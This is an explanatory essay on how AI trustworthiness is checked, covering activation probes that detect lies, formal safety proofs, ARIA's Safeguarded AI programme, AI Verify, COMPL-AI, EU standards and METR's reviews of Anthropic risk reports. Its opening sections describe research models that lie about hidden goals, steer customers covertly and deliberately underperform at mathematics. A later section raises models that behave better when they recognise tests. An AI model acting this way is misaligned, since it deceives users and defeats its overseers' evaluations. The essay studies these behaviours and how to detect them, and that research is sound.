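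In the most striking test, two models each deny having a particular hidden goal. Only one of them has it, so a reader can't tell from the text which one is lying. A probe that read the models' activations flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. Given a randomly chosen lie and a randomly chosen honest denial, the probe scores the lie higher 99.5% of the time. This is good evidence that activations can contain information about honesty that is missing from the output.

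The same measure was above 90% for five of eight models with hidden goals, 81% and 83% for two that conceal a belief about the user's gender, and 63% for one that deliberately does badly at mathematics. Seven of the eight came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had scored about 75% by this measure. But Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a judge could recognise from the written reasoning, which may have made their test easier. Their probe also did only about as well as a much simpler method, which is to ask the model whether it responded truthfully and compare the probabilities it assigns to admitting and denying a lie.

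When lies are rare, most of the probe's alarms can be false even with a 3% false alarm rate. If 100 of 10,000 replies are lies, the probe flags 94 of them and also flags 297 of the 9,900 honest replies, so about three quarters of its alarms are false.

### How to check a lie detector

To measure a lie detector's accuracy, researchers need examples that they know to be lies. That requires knowing what the model believes, and finding that out is itself a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues call this a circularity. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some other method can already expose.

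Training a model to state a falsehood doesn't solve the problem. A model trained to call the sky green may know that this is false, but it may also have come to believe it, or have learned to say it by reflex, without any underlying belief. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that these models believed the opposite of what they stated. Both high and low scores on such models are therefore hard to interpret.

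For their own models, they looked for the hidden belief in the written reasoning and in new tasks that indirectly depended on it, such as the French translation. On average, the two versions of the gender model acted on the trained belief in 60% and 78% of these tasks. This is reasonable evidence that the models held the belief, since a belief ought to affect more than the answers to direct questions, but some labels could still be wrong.

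The circularity also affects how researchers interpret failures. When Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe did badly on the model that hides its mathematical ability, they concluded that the probe was probably right, because the model might not have believed it had the hidden goal in that context. Once an example of the behaviour appeared in the conversation, the probe's score rose from 63% to 93%. Their explanation is plausible, but if researchers can call the label wrong whenever a detector's output contradicts it, the detector becomes hard to refute. They therefore need separate evidence of what the model believes each time.

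Ordinary coding errors can also inflate results. An influential probe from 2025 reportedly caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest replies. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that set its threshold, and after they corrected it, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%.

Sifakis's formula refers to what x knows, which assumes that x has one set of beliefs. That assumption may not hold for a single set of weights, as another of Hollinsworth and colleagues' models illustrates. The model steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, but treats users of the free version normally. It denies having a hidden goal in both settings. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users. The team suggests that the character the model plays for free users may "believe" that it has no such goal.

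Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other auditing methods. The newer probes weaken that conclusion somewhat, but nobody has yet shown that they work on a model trained to evade them. *AgentDecept* (2026) also cites warnings against treating a probe's score as a direct measure of a model's beliefs. Even a perfect lie detector would not measure trustworthiness, because a model that sincerely believes its harmful behaviour is right has nothing to lie about, as *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues.

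### Facts that are not in the code

Sifakis argues that trustworthiness also depends on institutions. He would not license an AI system merely for passing the same driving test or medical examination as a person, because examiners assume that human candidates understand the world in ways the test doesn't cover. People also trust doctors partly because doctors must follow rules and can be punished for breaking them, but Sifakis writes that "it does not make sense to put a machine in jail". Responsibility must therefore stay with the people and organisations that build and operate the system.

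He is right about where responsibility should lie, but jail is a poor test of whether something can be trustworthy. A company can't be jailed either, yet people have reason to trust one that must pay for the harm it causes. Punishment matters largely because it gives people a motive to behave well when nobody can inspect their thoughts. If we could inspect machines reliably enough, inspection could partly take the place of punishment. We can already rely on insertion sort without any threat of punishment, because a proof covers everything it will do.

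The institutional view is much stronger for systems that nobody can specify fully. A chatbot that gives medical advice will make mistakes that no test anticipated, and its users need to know who will notice, correct the fault and compensate them. Two companies could run chatbots with identical code and weights. One might accept liability for errors and have doctors review doubtful answers, while the other disclaims responsibility and keeps no records. Patients would have good reason to trust the first service more, but a validator that reads only the code and weights could not distinguish the two.

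## Proposals to prove AI systems safe in the physical world

Much of what makes an AI system safe or dangerous lies outside its code and weights, so some researchers want to formally model its surroundings too and prove how the system will affect them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call this family of proposals guaranteed safe AI. They want AI systems in critical roles to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and argue that testing alone cannot provide that much assurance. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release.

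### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system satisfies the specification if the world behaves as the world model describes.

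This is Wing's E, M ⊨ P with a much larger E, and Wing co-wrote the paper. The larger E allows a specification to include outcomes. Without it, one can prove that a controller never turns the steering wheel more than 30 degrees, but not that the car stays on the road. Verified controllers already use small world models, such as simplified equations of flight.

A "guaranteed" safe system can still carry some risk. For example, a verifier might show that the probability of a fatal accident is below one in a billion per hour. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the public should ideally deliberate about such limits.

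They rank the options for each part by how much safety it would provide. World models range from none, through descriptions that human experts have fully audited, to simplifications proved faithful to the laws of physics. The verifier has eleven levels. Fuzzing is in the middle, and only the top three levels provide strong guarantees: a search with a measure of how much is left to cover, a sound limit on the probability of failure, and a proof short enough for people to read.

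A world model also has to represent what its designers don't know. It uses probabilities where the designers can estimate them. Where they can't, it can specify a set of possibilities, and the proof must cover every one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the second approach for human behaviour, because predicting accurately what people will do would itself require an AI system about as capable as a person.

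During operation, the verifier would have to approve the AI system's outputs before they took effect. A monitor would compare observations with the world model and switch to a simpler backup controller if they did not match. The backup is needed because turning off a controller can be unsafe, as it would be in a car on a motorway.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, made a more sweeping proposal for secure hardware that would operate only with a valid proof. Drones would not fly and DNA synthesis machines would not run unless someone had proved the action safe. They expect most of the AI on such hardware to be ordinary code designed for verification, which AI models would write or extract from trained networks. In their view, "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled as formal systems". In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said the laws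 of physics should make harm impossible.

### Proving that one car will not hit another

One example of a proof about the physical world involves a rule for self-driving cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed the rule at the company Mobileye as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which they present in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted a proof because road tests would take too long. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, so showing that a car is a thousand times safer would require about 30 billion miles of driving, repeated whenever the software changed.

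Their specification requires that a car never cause an accident. No one can guarantee that a car will never be in an accident, because on a busy motorway the surrounding cars can always hit it. They break the requirement down into five rules, the first of which is not to hit someone from behind.

Suppose the front car may suddenly brake at any rate up to b_f. The rear car takes a time ρ to react, during which it may still be accelerating at up to a, and then brakes at a rate of at least b_r. If their speeds are v_f and v_r, the safe distance is

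d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while reacting, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. Let both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 1 s, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², braking of at least 4 m/s² by the rear car and braking of at most 8 m/s² by the front car. Then

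d = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m

The formula compares only the two cars' stopping positions, which is enough because the front car brakes harder. After their speeds become equal, the rear car is faster, and the gap shrinks until both cars stop. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Induction extends the result to a whole journey. Whenever the gap falls to the limit, the rear car responds as described until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. After stopping, it waits for a safe gap before setting off. Each stretch of the journey therefore starts and ends safely, with no collision in between. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion.

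Now suppose the front car has better brakes and can slow down at 10 m/s². The formula gives 61.5 m. A car following at 56.5 m could hit the one in front at about 6 m/s, or 23 km/h. The first proof is still valid, because it says only that there will be no collision if the front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. The car is no longer safe because that condition is false. The other conditions matter even more:

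| What changes | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.5 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| The rear car takes 1.5 s to react | 73.4 m |
| The rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 76.7 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 81.5 m |

The last row makes no assumption about the front car's brakes, so better brakes cannot invalidate it. But it requires the rear car to stay four seconds behind, and other drivers would probably keep moving into the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that such caution would obstruct traffic, and want regulators to set the values. The values in the proof therefore partly reflect a decision about how much risk to accept to keep traffic moving.

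The proof also takes the cars' positions and speeds as given. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensor errors separately, with statistics from about 100,000 hours of driving. If the camera fails to detect the car in front, the software has no distance to put into the formula.

### A proof concerns the formal model

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued that a proof relates a program to a formal model, and that no proof can establish how well the model fits the world. For example, in October 1960 an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack because its radar had detected the rising moon. Nobody had thought of the moon when specifying how the system should respond, so a proof that the program met its specification would not have prevented the false alarm.

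James Fetzer made a similar argument about computers in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). In his view, people can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a mathematical object, but a running program is a physical process, so only experience can show that the machine behaves as the theorems assume.

Faster computers or better proof tools will not remove this objection. Dalrymple and colleagues largely accept it, but reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The car example supports them. A regulator can read the figure of 8 m/s² and dispute it. A network trained on driving data also relies on some value for how hard other cars brake, but nobody can look it up.

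They also want the guarantee to reflect doubts about the world model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million and the car makes ten decisions a second, an hour's drive has 36,000 steps, and the formula guarantees safety with a probability of only about 96.5%. To guarantee a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, ε would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The formula is pessimistic, since most errors in a world model would not cause a crash. But ε has to come from observation, and collecting enough evidence for so small a value could be as hard as driving the 30 billion miles.

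A safety proof helps most when its assumptions are easier to test than the whole system. For example, an engineer can test an assumption about how hard various cars brake in one afternoon on a test track, but measuring how often a self-driving car will kill someone takes much longer.

Sanjit Seshia, who also co-wrote the paper, had described with colleagues why an AI system's surroundings are hard to model. A car's sensors show only part of the road, and its designers may not know which facts matter or how many other road users there will be. If the formal model allows other vehicles to do anything, an accident is always possible, and the verifier will reject every design. Seshia and colleagues therefore recommend combining probabilities with sets of possibilities.

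They also suggest that a tool should work out which assumptions are sufficient for safety, so that the system can check whether they hold while it is running. This would catch some errors in time. For example, a car could detect rain and increase its following distance before it needed to brake. But if it doesn't learn that the car in front can brake at 10 m/s² until that car does so, then to avoid a collision it may have to brake harder than the proof assumed.

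Tegmark and Omohundro argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. They say that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI system may find it. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every situation allowed by a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Their argument works for a computer with finitely many states that the axioms describe completely. For the physical world, a missing proof may only mean that the axioms are too weak. For example, without a limit on the front car's braking, nobody can prove that 80 m is a safe distance at these speeds, because the axioms allow the car to stop instantly, which no real car can do by braking.

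*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a different objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a proof based on current physics might stop being relevant when physicists revise their theories. This is also an objection of principle, but a weak one. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are reliable in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. A proof is much more likely to fail because engineers overlooked a known object, such as the moon, than because physics changed.

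### Dickson's five limitations

A defence of the proposal, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, names two critiques as the most substantive: Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, and a talk by the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson doubts that formal verification will soon provide strong guarantees against the most serious threats from AI, and gives five reasons:

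| Limitation | Dickson's example | Principle or present cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs are about symbols and not about the physical world | Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but not the landing | Principle |
| The most serious threats are too complex to model | In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells | Mostly cost |
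| Nobody can collect enough data about the starting conditions | A map of one millionth of a human brain took years to make and filled 1.4 petabytes | Mostly cost |
| AI will not help enough with modelling until it is too late | Experts have already spent millions of hours on such models | Cost |
| A proof does not show that a given machine is the one it describes | A DNA synthesis machine might have a hidden backdoor or a manufacturing defect | Principle, though inspection helps |

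Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission will fail, so software proven to be perfect would still leave about 80% of that risk.

Dickson also writes that most supporters of guaranteed safe AI hope to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that the approach does not rely on guaranteeing a 0% failure rate, because the specification can include probabilities. He now works for ARIA, a British government research agency that funds work on the proposal. He is right about Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, but Dickson's description better fits Tegmark's demand for physical impossibility. In either case, the probability that a verifier calculates is only as reliable as the world model.

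### Biology, persuasion and the size of the problem

Dickson's argument about complexity is strongest for biology. Tegmark and Omohundro propose DNA synthesis machines that would have to prove a sequence is safe for humans before making it. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) points out that biologists don't know what much of the DNA and RNA already in the human body does, and says the plan requires something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

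Dalrymple and colleagues also mention a much easier goal, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. In simplified form, the specification might be

for every sequence s, if s contains a sequence on the list, then the machine does not make s

The software part of this is an ordinary theorem about strings of letters and needs no simulation of a human body. It would be useful, but biologists would still have to decide which sequences belong on the list, and it wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed. A machine that refused every order would also satisfy the theorem, so Dalrymple and colleagues' fuller specification requires the machine to accept beneficial sequences. It also requires an AI system to verify that the risk from each sequence is below a set limit, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies again.

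It is unclear how much of this objection rests on current limits on computing power. A detailed simulation of the body is not obviously impossible, and a cautious approximation might need far less detail. But more computing power would not fill gaps in knowledge about what a molecule does, which researchers must discover in a laboratory.

For chatbots, it is not even clear what the specification should say. Dickson notes that a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, so whether a reply is misinformation may depend on what its recipient does with it. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, and that people disagree about what counts as harm. That disagreement is a problem in principle, because more computation will not settle it.

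*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* says that guaranteed safe AI is meant partly for systems that might be unsafe to talk to because they can exploit human psychology. A reader asked how anyone would write a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a description that includes everything a person might do. The car example avoids this difficulty because the front driver can affect the gap in only a few ways. A description that allowed a person to respond to a text in any way would be sound, but almost no text could then be proved harmless.

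Hatfield-Dodds further objects that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. This limit comes from the amount of computation verification currently takes, and it applies only to plans that verify the network itself. Dalrymple and colleagues would also accept a verifier that checks each output, however the network produced it. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a world model doesn't solve the safety problem ("you've just moved it around a bit"), because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather have researchers study directly what could go wrong. Moving the problem is worthwhile when it leaves something easier to check, such as a car's brakes, but it achieves much less when it leaves a question about all of human biology.

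Progress has weakened Dickson's prediction about AI more than the other limitations he described. He expected AI to help with proofs, but AI agents now write millions of lines of them in weeks and are getting better at writing specifications. His doubt about modelling has held up better, because many of the missing facts have to come from experiments and measurements, which take time no matter how fast an AI system can reason.

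Tamper-resistant hardware, which Tegmark and Omohundro propose, partly addresses the last limitation he describes. It erases its secret keys if someone interferes with it. But a buyer would still need evidence that the factory built the hardware according to the design in the proof.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in the physical economy under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifier, or "gatekeeper". In April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine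 teams were to develop methods for giving AI systems such guarantees in applications.

The programme has since changed course twice. In late 2025 it cancelled its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team and moved the £18 million to software tools for writing and checking formal models. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected ordinary AI development to provide many of the necessary capabilities soon. In 2026 ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that first-round projects will run to their scheduled end.

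In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, gives two reasons for the new direction: AI has advanced faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Neither reason implies that physical systems proved impossible to model, but the change postpones the larger demonstration that could have answered Dickson.

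By December 2026 ARIA was funding eight security projects with £22 million, whose targets include software that confines AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. In its call for these projects, ARIA (2026) argues that reducing the opportunities for cyberattack would let defenders concentrate their limited resources elsewhere. As a precedent, Ammann cites an American military research programme that put verified components, including the seL4 microkernel, into vehicles such as a manned helicopter, where they withstood sustained attacks by test teams. The proofs covered only the software, not the helicopter's flight.

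In one of the remaining physical projects, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of the processes involved. It is now working with companies to build and test AI tools that use these models. Supply chains are a sensible place to try the method because stock levels and delivery times are much easier to describe than the effects of a virus. However, a formal model of deliveries can still omit a strike or a closed port.

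Other teams are working on the theory. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, their task is to define languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models, specifications and proofs. The languages must combine a computer's discrete steps with continuous motion and several kinds of uncertainty. Some of these projects have ended and others continue. If they succeed, world models will take less work to write, but the projects cannot provide the measurements the models need.

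The critics have fewer objections to the programme's new emphasis on verified software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write it, as long as nobody treats this as a substitute for other safety work. A comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes most of the proposal as immature or unworkable, but the part about software security as worth saving. Tegmark has been moving in the same direction, and in *Provably Safe AI* (2025) he recommends using powerful networks to write verified code instead of deploying the networks directly.

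Ammann also acknowledges some of the objections of principle in the plan. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully, and that recipients of a proof need good reason to believe it is about the system in question. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether it will fund another round of applications before then.

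## Official checklists and test kits for trustworthy AI

The European Union and the United States both published lists, similar to Wing's, of what makes AI trustworthy before people had agreed on how to test most of the items. In April 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission named seven requirements. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) followed in January 2023 with seven characteristics, as part of a voluntary framework for managing risk.

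In the table, a test counts as accepted if specialists agree on what to measure, even if they disagree about what score is good enough.

| EU requirement | Closest NIST characteristics | Numerical tests |
|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | Accepted for accuracy on a fixed test set, rival tests for robustness and security, none for safety in general |
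| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Accepted for published statistics, none for consent |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Accepted for electricity use, none for effects on society |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Rival tests |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Rival tests for explanations |
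| Human agency and oversight | None | None |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent | None |

Each accepted test covers only part of an entry, as differential privacy covers only part of privacy.

Rival tests can disagree without either being wrong, as happens with methods for explaining a model's output. Suppose a model gives an applicant 10 points for having both a high income and savings, and no points otherwise. Removing either one lowers the score by 10, so a method that measures this drop values each at 10. SHAP, another popular method, adds the two facts in every possible order and averages what each contributes. Each contributes 0 when added first and 10 when added second, so SHAP values each at 5. Both calculations are correct, but they measure the importance of savings in slightly different ways.

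Human oversight has no numerical test because it depends on whether a person has the time, knowledge and authority to overrule the system. NIST warns that a system is only as trustworthy as its weakest characteristic, which is a reason not to average the entries. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who belonged to the EU group, rejected the idea of trustworthy AI because, he argued, only people can be trustworthy.

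### AI Verify

Singapore's government launched AI Verify, a software version of this kind of list, in 2022. It covers eleven principles, most of which are also on the EU's list. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, the toolkit tracks 85 "testable criteria" in eleven checklists, but has technical tests only for fairness, explainability and robustness. For the other eight principles, a company fills in a checklist.

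For the technical tests, the user uploads test data and a trained model that works on tables or images. The toolkit runs the model on the data without examining its weights. According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, the robustness test measures how much accuracy falls when the inputs are disturbed. This doesn't prove local robustness, but the toolkit already has the model file, so a future version could pass small networks to a verifier.

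The fairness test turns the principle that a system should not discriminate unintentionally into a number. The toolkit does this by comparing groups, which leaves out discrimination between individuals and any unfairness in how the data came about. Someone then has to choose a measure. The options include statistical parity (also called demographic parity) and equal opportunity, which compares only the people who deserve a favourable decision.

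If a bank approves 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 20 of 100 in group B, but 80% of the good borrowers in each group, the groups differ by 30 percentage points on statistical parity and by zero on equal opportunity. The final report presents such results as charts. A chart of equal opportunity would accurately show no difference, but someone who saw only that chart would not learn that group A gets two and a half times as many loans as group B.

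A checklist can also miss whether a control works in practice. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* describes human agency and oversight as the ability to put suitable controls in place, with people involved at the right point. A company using the framework describes its process and cites evidence, such as a written policy. Suppose a hospital's policy says that a doctor reviews every diagnosis an AI model makes. If the doctor has only ten seconds for each case, the policy is poor evidence of oversight, even though it is good evidence that the hospital has thought about it. The checklist may never reveal this problem unless it includes a question about how long the doctor has.

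The makers of AI Verify make fairly modest claims about its results. The framework's summary report shows a company's "alignment" with the framework, and AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) says that the toolkit "verifies claimed performance". At the launch, Singapore's regulator said that AI Verify does not set ethical standards or guarantee that a system is safe or free of bias, so there is no overall pass mark. A company may assess itself, and because it runs the toolkit on its own models, AI Verify has not produced a public ranking. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* shows what a finished assessment looks like, with the eleven principles grouped into five areas.

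### COMPL-AI

COMPL-AI is based on a law, the EU's AI Act, rather than a list of principles. The Act places duties on suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and on developers of general-purpose AI models. Researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI translated these duties into technical requirements and then into benchmarks for language models. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) reports results for 12 models. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) puts the number of benchmarks at about 27.

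One of them, the BoolQ Contrast Set, tests robustness. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and a contrast set changes a question slightly so that the right answer changes too. For example, a passage might describe the Danube as Europe's second-longest river. The right answer to "Is the Danube the longest river in Europe?" is then no, and the right answer to "Is the Danube the second-longest river in Europe?" is yes. A model that only matches the topic of the question to the topic of the passage will answer both the same way and get one wrong.

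The legal duty behind this test is in Article 15 of the Act. Something disappears at every step from the article to the score:

| Step | Content | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" | |
| Technical requirement | A language model should be robust and predictable | Faults elsewhere in the system, backup plans, and any judgement of what was possible |
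| Test | Pairs of slightly different questions about short passages | The task, language and users of the actual product |
| Score | A number between 0 and 1 | Which mistakes the model made and how much harm they would do |

The first loss is the largest, because Article 15 applies to the whole system and the benchmark tests only the language model. A company that screens job applicants might use a robust language model and still break the law because its software mixes up two applicants' files. A weak language model might be acceptable if the company checks its output in some other way.

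Averaging results from several benchmarks also hides low scores. A model that scores 0.9 on four robustness benchmarks and 0.4 on a fifth averages 0.8, though by NIST's principle the 0.4 matters most. The benchmarks are public, so their questions may have been in the model's training data.

Reuters published some of the scores in October 2024. Claude 3 Opus had the highest average, 0.89. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 0.46 for avoiding discriminatory output, and Llama 2 13B Chat scored 0.42 for resisting prompt hijacking, in which an attacker disguises a harmful instruction as a legitimate one. These models are long out of date, but the scores show that a model can do well on one requirement and badly on another.

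*AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* concludes from the results that none of the 12 models fully complies with the Act. The scores do not support that conclusion, because the Act does not set a passing score for BoolQ. A low score is a good reason to investigate, but even a perfect one would not establish compliance, since COMPL-AI has no technical requirement for human agency. *COMPL-AI Framework* is more careful. It finds serious shortcomings in the benchmarks as well as the models, and notes that developers might be able to show better compliance by giving regulators information they currently keep private.

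### European standards

The EU planned for technical standards to help suppliers comply with its AI Act. Under the Act, a high-risk system that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that they missed this deadline and a later one in August 2025.

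The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the duties, partly because the standards were missing. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as hiring and credit, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendment is mostly cosmetic and only gives the EU more time.

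By late October 2026, the only harmonised standard under the AI Act was EN 18286, which took legal effect on October 14 according to Digital Policy Alert. It sets requirements for a company's quality management system, not for the program the company supplies. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* says that the standard turns legal requirements into processes "which can be verified". Here, verification means that an auditor confirms that a company has the required procedures and follows them. Good procedures make faults less likely, but a company could follow all of them and still sell a biased hiring tool.

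The other standards for high-risk systems were still in development. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, and relies instead on a code of practice that does not bring the same presumption of compliance. On November 27 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards are written. This openness matters because a standard may settle questions that the law left open, such as which measure of fairness to use.

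Formal methods play only a small part in these official checks. The EU AI Act requires suppliers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, which stops them from picking a measure to suit their results, but it does not require proofs. An international standard from 2023, ISO/IEC 24029-2, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. A supplier could offer such an assessment as evidence, but it would not create a presumption that the system complies.

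### Assurance cases

Someone still has to combine this evidence. One way to do so is an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write such arguments about safety. The case breaks a main claim down into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly. For a self-driving car, the main claim might be that it will not hit the car in front on a dry motorway, with these claims beneath it:

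1. The software keeps a safe distance if the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and the measurements are right. The evidence is a machine-checked proof.
2. No car on these roads brakes harder than that. The evidence comes from a test track.
3. The sensors measure distance and speed accurately enough. The evidence is statistics from test drives.
4. The car runs the software that the proof covers. The evidence is a comparison of the two binaries.
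5. Nothing else could make the car hit the one in front. The evidence is the engineers' own search for hazards.

Software can check the proof and compare the binaries, but people have to judge the other three claims. The fifth claim is the hardest to support because it concerns things nobody has thought of, just as the designers of the early-warning station in Greenland hadn't thought of the moon.

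A written case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case should have revealed the danger, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and treated the work largely as paperwork.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

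AI companies have begun to write similar arguments about their most capable models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that an AI model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide. Others are that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that if it had, safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in some cases. The seventh, "Threat modeling is sufficient", has the same role as the fifth claim about the car.

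Several of these claims are weaker if models can recognise tests, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that they may do so more often than it believes. A model that behaved better whenever it recognised a test could undermine the claims about both hidden abilities and unnoticed misalignment, so these two claims are not independent safeguards.

The claims also use words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which are hard to combine. Suppose safeguards would stop 60% of the catastrophes that a misaligned model might otherwise cause. The remaining risk is 0.4% if "very unlikely" means a 1% chance of such a model, and 2% if it means a 5% chance. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether either figure counts as low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" in February to "low" in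 August.

In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

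An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited expires as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also relied partly on limited capabilities, for models that Anthropic has since surpassed several times. Evidence that one model is too weak to do much damage will not carry over to the next, though evidence that its safeguards work might.

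METR had already judged a conclusion separately from the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research and development was very low. It found, among other problems, that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in the risk report alone, but it agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do such work.

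A proof checker assesses only the proof it is given, so it rejects an invalid proof of a true theorem without determining whether the theorem is true. Experts can draw on anything they know, which helps when the written case is poor. But this also means they can agree with a conclusion without endorsing the argument for it, and a reader who hears only that METR agreed could easily miss this.

### Who checks the experts

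Unlike a proof checker, reviewers also have interests and limited access. The October review was, by its own description, "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR discloses the social ties. The criticism is a fair objection to treating METR like a regulator, but METR's willingness to call the risk report inadequate is some evidence of independence.

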